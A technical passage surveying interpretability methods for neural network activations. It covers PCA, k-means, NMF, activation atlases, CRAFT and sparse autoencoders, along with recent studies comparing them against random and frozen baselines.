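(2, 3, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0)

If the first part stands for wheels and the second for windows, the third photograph contains both. This exact answer is unique, apart from the order and scale of the parts, because the first two photographs each contain only one part. If the photographs were all mixtures, such as (2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 4), those two vectors could serve as the parts and would fit just as well.

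PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, here (1.33, 2, 1.33). It then returns (0.47, −0.75, 0.47), which accounts for 75 percent of the variance, and (0.53, 0.66, 0.53), which accounts for the rest.

| Photograph | Contents | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | Wheels | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| (0, 3, 0) | Windows | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| (2, 3, 2) | Both | −0.1 | 1.4 |

The first component contrasts wheels with windows, and the second mainly separates the photograph that contains both from the other two. Neither component represents a single part, but the two ends of the first are informative. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which applies PCA to vectors that summarize pieces of text, treats the two ends of each component as separate features because they often represent distinct concepts.

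The two components span the same plane as the NMF parts. Rotating them within that plane can give (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0), which are the NMF parts scaled to length 1. The rotation doesn't change the fit to the data, so reconstruction error gives no basis for choosing between the two pairs. *SCoCCA* (2026) includes rotated principal components among its baselines.

With two groups, k-means puts the second and third photographs together because the squared distance between them is 8, slightly less than the 9 between the first and third. The group averages are (2, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 1), so the second direction is mostly windows with some wheels. With three groups, each photograph is its own group average, so k-means treats the mixture as a third kind of thing.

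If every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head adds little to the variance, and PCA on those photographs may miss it. PCA can also reconstruct activations with negative values, which a ReLU never produces. The averages from k-means stay close to real activations but cannot describe an image as a combination of features. Standard NMF can, but it needs non-negative activations, so it suits layers that follow a ReLU.

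### The Activation Atlas

The Activation Atlas groups activation vectors by their positions on a map. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the procedure for InceptionV1 has five steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Give each vector a place on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
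3. Lay a grid over the map and average the original vectors in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average by inversion, in the loose, cosine-weighted form described earlier.
5. Label each cell with the class it most supports, estimated by averaging h · ∇S(c) over the cell's vectors.

In the atlas for layer mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground and water. Some paths across the atlas also look orderly. One goes from water to a beach to rocky cliffs, and along another the number of people in the picture changes.

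The article warns that these paths are smooth on the map but may not be smooth in activation space. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0), (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 10) are all 14.1 apart, but no four points on a flat map can be equally far from one another. The map has to place some pairs closer together than others, so a line between two of the points may run past a third that is not between them in activation space.

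The average of a cell's activations also might not resemble the activation vector of any photograph, yet inversion will still produce a picture for it. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which is far from both. The article reports, without giving measurements, that pictures of k-means averages were subjectively worse and less interpretable, even though those averages lie close to groups of real activations by definition.

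There is some evidence that the pictures show how the network behaves. In the atlas for "great white shark", one cell seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. Ten patches found this way, each tested on 1,000 photographs, caused the intended mistake about two times in five, and about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. But they had picked the patches by hand, and they acknowledged that many other pictures in the atlas would have had little or no effect.

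Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. They replaced UMAP with t-SNE, a similar algorithm, used grids of 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells, and matched each average by strict inversion. Four pathologists then labelled the pictures. The researchers measured how well the pathologists agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

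| Atlas | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Smaller set of cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Eleven cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers | All separate | 0.11 |

Adenocarcinomas are cancers that start in glandular tissue. The pathologists also agreed less about real images when the categories were finer, so the low figures partly reflect how similar the cancers look. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because four people can give a misleading picture the same label.

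### CRAFT: parts of a class

An atlas cell shows a whole activation vector and does not separate its parts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use NMF to find the parts that make up a class:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels.
2. Cut random crops from them and resize each crop to the network's input size.
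3. Record the crops' activations in a late layer, averaging each channel over all positions.
4. Factor the activations into U and W. Each column of W is a concept direction.
5. For each concept, show the crops with the largest coefficients in U, along with an image optimized for its direction in W.

With step 3, grass counts as the same concept whether it is at the top or the bottom of a picture. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50, the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The method also gave a possible reason why a network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

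The crops and the optimized image in step 5 can show different features, because a coefficient in U is not a dot product with a column of W. Suppose the parts are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A crop with activation vector (2, 2) consists entirely of the second part, with coefficients (0, 2). Its dot product with the first part is still 2, while a crop with activation vector (1, 0), which consists entirely of the first part, has a dot product of only 1. *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general difference between measuring a component and rebuilding activations from it. PCA uses the same direction for both. In independent component analysis (ICA), the two directions generally differ, much like filters and patterns. NMF has no fixed measuring direction, so finding the coefficients for each new input requires solving a small optimization problem.

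A part can describe the activations well without affecting the network's answer, so CRAFT measures importance separately. The program multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network to get the class score Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

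This index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can change. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the two indices are 0.9 and 0.1. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by this index than when they ranked them by TCAV.

Late layers may merge several concepts, because a classifier represents images of the same class more similarly toward its output. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops with the largest coefficients for it, records their activations in an earlier layer, and factors those into subconcepts. In a test of this step, the researchers showed people five crops and asked which one came from a different concept. Experts were right 70 percent of the time for the original concepts and 75 percent for the subconcepts,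 while other participants were right 61 and 67 percent of the time. Only the increase among the other participants was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop better matched the subconcept or its parent, people chose the subconcept about three quarters of the time, though a smaller, more uniform group has an obvious advantage in that comparison.

Another experiment tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. ACE is an older method that cuts photographs into segments and groups the segments with k-means. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps.

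| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

CRAFT raised participants' accuracy from about 62 to 94 percent for huskies and wolves, which is strong evidence that its concepts can be useful. For foxes, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. The comparison with ACE doesn't show that NMF is better than k-means, because the methods also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the concepts.

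### Splitting one neuron into several directions

Clustering can also start from a single neuron, much as Wei and colleagues started from a class. For the neuron that responds to apples and sports scenes, O'Mahony and colleagues took the 100 most activating images from a set with 130 photographs per ImageNet class. They first used agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups until those left are further apart than a chosen threshold. They then ran k-means with the resulting number of groups and removed outliers and any group with fewer than five images. Finally, they averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled each average to length 1.

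The apple and sports neuron had a third group of three images with a net-like pattern, which this rule discarded. Only 52 of the 100 images remained, so the two clean directions do not account for everything that strongly activates the neuron. Another neuron, which responded to many elliptical objects, produced a single group. A third neuron responded to underwater scenes, and its images split into a group of scuba divers and a group of general scenes, such as coral. These two groups merged at a higher threshold, so whether this neuron appears to have one concept or two depends on the threshold.

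Eight people, three of them experts, evaluated concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer. Each person answered four questions about which image didn't belong and four about whether they agreed with a proposed label. They identified the right image all 32 times and agreed with the label 31 times (97 percent). The results suggest that the top images are coherent, but the test did not check whether the labels predicted responses to other photographs.

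O'Mahony and colleagues also found that the images in a group had a higher cosine similarity to their concept vector than to the neuron's direction. This is almost guaranteed, because the concept vector is an average of the group's activation vectors and so points towards them.

### One index for neurons and other directions

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of direction using one interpretability index. The index for a direction u is the average pairwise similarity of the five images that score highest on u. For most of the analysis, they measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images using the activations of a separate network.

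They first checked the measure against a large set of human answers to forced-choice questions about neurons. LPIPS predicted these answers fairly well for the first two of a ResNet50's four stages, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They therefore restricted the main comparison to the first stage of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 256 neurons. The candidates were the neurons and the directions found by PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder.

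k-means did best, with an average index of −0.0159, while the best average among the other methods was −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so the size of this difference has no direct meaning. Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made little difference. Directions halfway between two k-means averages scored much lower than the averages themselves, which suggests that the averages are better than nearby mixtures of them.

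In a simulated forced-choice test, k-means directions were also more predictable than neurons, including when the questions used less extreme activations. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by class label.

The index favours k-means because k-means groups similar activation vectors, and the index is higher when a direction's top images are similar. In an early layer, similar activations tend to come from images with similar colours and textures, which LPIPS also detects. Random directions often have coherent top images too, so coherence is weak evidence that the network learned a feature. Klindt and colleagues also found that k-means directions were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained network. Training shifted the similarity from colour towards class labels but did not create the gap in interpretability.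 The result therefore supports using k-means to describe groups of images, but it doesn't show that the network learned those directions as features.

The researchers also tried adding neurons in pairs, which gives 32,640 combinations for 256 neurons. Most sums had a lower index than the better of the two neurons, but many had a higher one, so searching over simple combinations can find more coherent directions. Pairs that tended to be active together did slightly better.

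### Comparisons since 2023

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared factorization methods on the last layer before the output in three networks. The figures below are for ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change between subsets of the data | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

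PCA has the lowest error because no other set of the same number of directions can fit the data better, even without PCA's restriction. It was also the least stable. When two components account for nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within their plane. Part of the instability could also come from the measure, since a component and its opposite are equally valid but have a cosine of −1.

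Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise, and *Sparks of Explainability* repeats that judgement. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) instead chose k-means for a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. With 20 concepts, k-means, PCA and NMF all gave about 99.3 percent accuracy, but k-means had the most zeros and the best score on FDD, a measure of faithfulness where lower is better (0.32, compared with 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for NMF). The best method depends on the network and on which measure the researcher values most.

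Changing the method sometimes makes little difference. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, which favors components that use few neurons. In four vision models, sparse PCA's average accuracy over 12 kinds of image was higher by less than 0.3 percentage points. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, k-means, PCA and a sparse autoencoder all found similar broad topics, such as therapy. This agreement makes it more credible that the topics are patterns in the data, but a model computing with those vectors might not use them.

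### Choices the data do not settle

The directions NMF finds depend on how many it is asked to find. For the three photographs above, NMF with a single part returns (0.47, 0.75, 0.47), a mixture of wheels and windows. With three parts, it can split wheels into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and still fit perfectly. PCA avoids this problem because adding components leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In an atlas, the size of the grid cells has a similar effect, because large cells can average away a feature.

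The directions also depend on which data is analyzed. CRAFT factors each class separately, while *ConSim* (2025), a benchmark of how well explanations help predict a model's output, uses one set of directions for the whole task. PCA on dog photographs alone may nearly miss a feature that they all share, even if that feature is prominent when all classes are analyzed together. An atlas can show only the activations in its sample, though 100,000 vectors were often enough to replace the full million.

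Researchers also disagree about the best layer. The last layer of ResNet50 scored best on Fel and colleagues' measures, whereas Gustav and colleagues inspected all 24 layers of their model and chose layer 14 because later ones seemed too fragmented. The choice can affect whether concepts appear separately. In InceptionV1, sand and water are separate in the atlas for mixed4c, but in mixed5b they appear fused into a single picture that supports "sandbar".

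Rescaling a neuron's activations can change the directions these methods find, even though the layer still contains the same information. If neuron 2 in the example had activations ten times as large, the first principal component would be about (−0.03, 1.00, −0.03), almost exactly that neuron's direction. If its activations were instead just 10 percent smaller, k-means would group the third photograph with the first rather than the second.

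Subtracting the overall average has a similar effect. Suppose a layer's average activation vector is (10, 10), and the averages for two groups of images are (12, 10) and (10, 12). The cosine similarity between the two group averages is 0.98, so images optimized for these directions could look nearly the same. After subtraction, the directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular. O'Mahony and colleagues used the group averages directly, while *SCoCCA* subtracts the overall average before applying k-means.

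## Sparse dictionaries and their comparison with chance

PCA, k-means and NMF usually describe a layer with far fewer directions than it has neurons. If the network stores more features than it has neurons, so few directions cannot separate them all. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this case.

### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis treats an activation vector h as a sum of feature directions:

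h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

The number of features m is much larger than the number of neurons, but for any one input nearly all the strengths a are zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer could read the features by taking the dot product of h with each direction and replacing negative results with zero.

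| Features present | Activation vector | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when one feature is present, half the correct size when two are, and zero when all three are. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

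Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so larger layers can fit many more directions that barely interfere with one another. A layer with 2,304 neurons, where the typical cosine is about 0.02, can fit many times 2,304 of them. If these directions represent features, each neuron overlaps slightly with many features, which would make it polysemantic.

### Encoder, code and decoder

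An SAE tries to recover the features from the activation vectors alone. Its encoder turns h into a long list of numbers z, the sparse code, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The function σ sets most entries to zero, for example by applying a ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimize

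‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A dictionary with more directions than neurons needs the second term because it can rebuild the same vector in many ways. In the example, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so the codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both give (2, 0). Their penalties are 2λ and 5λ, so training favours the code with a single active latent.

The penalty makes latents activate slightly too weakly. For example, if the correct activation is 2 and λ is 0.1, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.1z is lowest at z = 1.95. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing those lengths or including them in the penalty.

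Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

### Pictures of latents in image networks

A latent has two directions that a researcher can visualize. Its encoder weights determine what activates it, while its decoder direction is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The two can differ, much as a filter and a pattern do. To see what activates a latent, a researcher maximizes its encoder score. Maximizing the score before the ReLU is safer, because the score after the ReLU has a derivative of zero when the latent is inactive on the starting image.

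In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network that contains unit 55. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many latents as the activations had entries. Gorton made optimized images with the 2017 recipe and also sampled photographs from ten intervals between zero and each latent's highest activation. Sampling across this range guards against names that fit only the top images.

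The clearest results are for curve detectors. InceptionV1's known ones leave gaps at some angles, and several new SAE latents responded to synthetic curves at those angles. Researchers had been unable to classify neuron 44 in an earlier layer, and the SAE split it into latents for brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrast and fine stripes.

Another neuron, 359 in layer mixed3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it into a latent for each orientation plus a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The third latent's maximum activation fell, and those of the other two rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the strength of the penalty partly determines which features appear.

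Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not claim to show systematically that its examples are typical. For the two deepest layers, the SAEs covered only one of the network's parallel branches. Training later SAEs on all branches of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches, so the original dictionaries had missed parts of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this line of work and named automated interpretation as the next step towards a view of the whole network.

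*SALVE* trained an SAE on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18, a small classifier, for ten kinds of object. The optimized image for one latent started as noise, developed circles and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. To test whether the classifier relies on such latents, the method permanently changes the classifier's final weights:

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is the weight from one neuron to one class, c is the latent's decoder entry for that neuron, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the latent for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. Suppressing a latent for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which look like columns, but slightly raised accuracy on chain saws.

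These edits are weak evidence for the particular directions. Because the formula uses the absolute value of c, the decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) produce the same edit, although they are 106 degrees apart. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depends on the neurons the latent writes to most strongly. Two rival methods, one without the SAE, suppressed classes about equally well.

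Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended optimized images to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. A latent can behave differently at different denoising steps, so they made separate images for up to three of the steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active latents. The procedure for each image was as follows:

1. Generate a starting picture while adding the latent's decoder direction to the layer.
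2. Convert it to the compressed form in which the model processes images.
3. Adjust the compressed image for 100 steps to raise the latent's activation, with penalties that keep its values in the normal range. For some latents, also add the amount of noise the model expects at that step.
4. Convert the result back into a picture.

The best result was for latent 9984. Its top dataset examples had no object or texture in common, but its optimized images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples also had this diagonal composition, which was hard to notice from them alone. Optimizing latent 10331 produced human figures at two steps. At a third step, its images were plain and resembled the starting picture, and the activation was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best step.

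Single channels of the same layer gave less coherent pictures, such as mixtures of fur, eyes and paws. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to the SAE, but they also used different penalties for latents and channels, and ten times the steering strength for latents. They judged the pictures by eye and sometimes chose settings that made the pictures match dataset examples. For instance, latent 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger random transformations produced cables, which its dataset examples also contained. Without the steered starting picture, every latent and channel in the tuning experiments gave noise. Running the whole procedure on random directions would be a useful control, since these would also get a steered starting picture.

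### Known features in artificial data

Nobody has a list of a real network's features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct settings for this data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

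The researchers counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, variable frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

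With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered just three of the 3,200 features. With variable frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 percent, so explained variance did not reveal that TopK had recovered several times as many features as the others.

The variable frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. With this spread, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences. An SAE that found only those features would explain much of the variance, and nearly all the recovered features were common. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception.

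The artificial features occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent averaged 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

In another respect, though, the test was unusually hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 19 other active features of strength 1 shift the score on a given direction by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the shift is about 0.26. The exact recovery rates may therefore not apply to language models, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can give a good reconstruction even when most of its directions are wrong.

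### Dictionaries held close to random directions

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether ordinary evaluations could distinguish a trained SAE from one in which chance had fixed an important part. They used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
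- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps random detection weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four kinds of test: explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a latent from its top examples and then predict which of 100 new passages would activate it. For probing, they selected the latents that best separate, say, positive from negative reviews, and trained a classifier on them. For editing, they changed the latents for a word such as "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan but still give French as its language.

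The soft-frozen version had an average interpretability score of 0.87, and the ordinary SAE had 0.90; guessing would give 0.5. The other results below are for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
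| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAE on most tests, but the frozen decoder, whose random directions stayed fixed, did not. It lost about a third of the explained variance and did much worse at editing. The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. Making no edit would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, only slightly better than no edit.

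By the same reasoning, editing reveals little in the other two layers tested, where every version, including the ordinary SAE, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

Probing with one latent is the least discriminating test, because the dictionary has 73,728 latents and one of them is likely to correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues answer the possible defence that SAEs represent concepts by groups of latents by noting that, with five latents, an ordinary SAE still led the best restricted version by only 3 to 8 percent. However, guessing alone would give much of each score. In the table, ordinary latents beat guessing by 0.34, and the frozen decoder's latents beat it by 0.29.

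The paper's overall claim that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is also too strong for some measures. Over three random seeds, ordinary SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The headline figures for BatchTopK combine different baselines. The probing result (0.69 against 0.72) is for the frozen decoder, while the editing result (0.73 against 0.72) is for the soft-frozen one.

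### How much a cosine of 0.8 allows

A soft-frozen direction is less random than it sounds. Let r be its random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to r. Training can move the latent to

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

This vector has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with u is 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of 1/48, or about 0.02, with u. The closest to u of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

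Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed region around any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen version's success must come from combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that is strongly aligned with it.

Adding several such latents together can give a direction closer to u than any one of them. If ten of them each have a cosine of 0.6 with u, their u components add up to 6, while their random components mostly cancel, leaving about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with u.

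An experiment with stricter limits shows how much this freedom matters. It used BatchTopK SAEs in the same layer, all with the same kind of random starting directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with u | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
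| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Allowing a cosine of just 0.31 with a chosen direction raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and accounted for most of the improvement in editing. Even a small learned part of the directions therefore has a large effect on both. Probing results hardly changed, which confirms that they provide little information about the directions.

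Korznikov and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end. Most decoder directions were still close to their starting points at that stage, and they suggest that SAEs may improve mainly through small adjustments. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a large learned component.

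A simpler explanation for the interpretability result is that descriptions of latents depend on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even when 64 percent of its decoder direction's squared length is left over from random initialization. For visualization, an image optimized for the encoder's score would match the description better than one optimized for the decoder direction.

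The researchers also ran a small image experiment comparing trained SAEs for four layers of CLIP's vision transformer with untrained SAEs of the same shape. For rarely active latents, they looked at photographs from several levels of activation. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the trained SAEs did not always differ sharply from the untrained ones. The researchers judged this by eye and made no optimized images.

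Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and interpreting the gap on each measure separately.

### Random networks

Restricted dictionaries test whether an SAE's own training matters. To test whether the network's training matters, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of the models with random weights. Some copies had weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others were the models before training.

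A language model wrote a description of each latent and then had to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from random and trained networks scored similarly. In another control, the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

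The contrast between the two controls suggests that the readable latents come from the input. A network with random weights still receives the same input vector whenever "Paris" occurs, and its layers transform that vector without erasing all the differences between words. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues propose that text is already a sparse mixture of concepts and that random networks preserve or even strengthen this structure, but they do not determine the mechanism.

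The trained and random networks could be distinguished by the entropy of each latent's activation over different words, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the control with fresh random inputs also had high entropy.

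Random networks do not always do as well as trained ones. The gap in interpretability between the two was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear differences for one-layer transformers and for networks trained on chess. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. A random-network control is therefore most important where the input already contains sparse, nameable parts, as photographs may well do. When Klindt and colleagues compared clustering methods, k-means directions had coherent top images even in an untrained image network.

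### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Another way to look for chance effects is to train the SAE again with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared only 30 percent of their latents, but this figure depends on how they matched latents. They paired each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

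For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two runs with 32,768 latents shared 42 percent of them. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more repeatable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported more than 90 percent of latents shared.

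Latents found in several runs had better descriptions on average, but many of the others were also interpretable. One of these others responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, so a single run can miss features that are easy to understand.

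The soft-frozen arithmetic suggests another reason for low overlap. Suppose two runs both learn to represent a feature u, but their latents stay near different random starts, r and r′, giving the directions 0.8r + 0.6u and 0.8r′ + 0.6u. Since r and r′ are almost perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The matching rule would treat them as different latents, although both point partly along u. This explanation would fit the finding that longer training increases overlap, and the result of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

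Repeatability is also separate from correctness. TopK recovered the most features from the artificial data but was less repeatable than ReLU SAEs on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to language models, where restricted versions of TopK remained competitive with the ordinary one.

### No obviously correct size

Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary would depend on the number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

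One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add latents from a larger dictionary and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the added latent represents something the smaller dictionary lacks, and usually rises if it duplicates something already there. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in a dictionary of 768. Adding these unmatched latents, one of which responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to reduce the error.

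The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with twice that many, so there was no obvious point at which to stop growing the dictionary.

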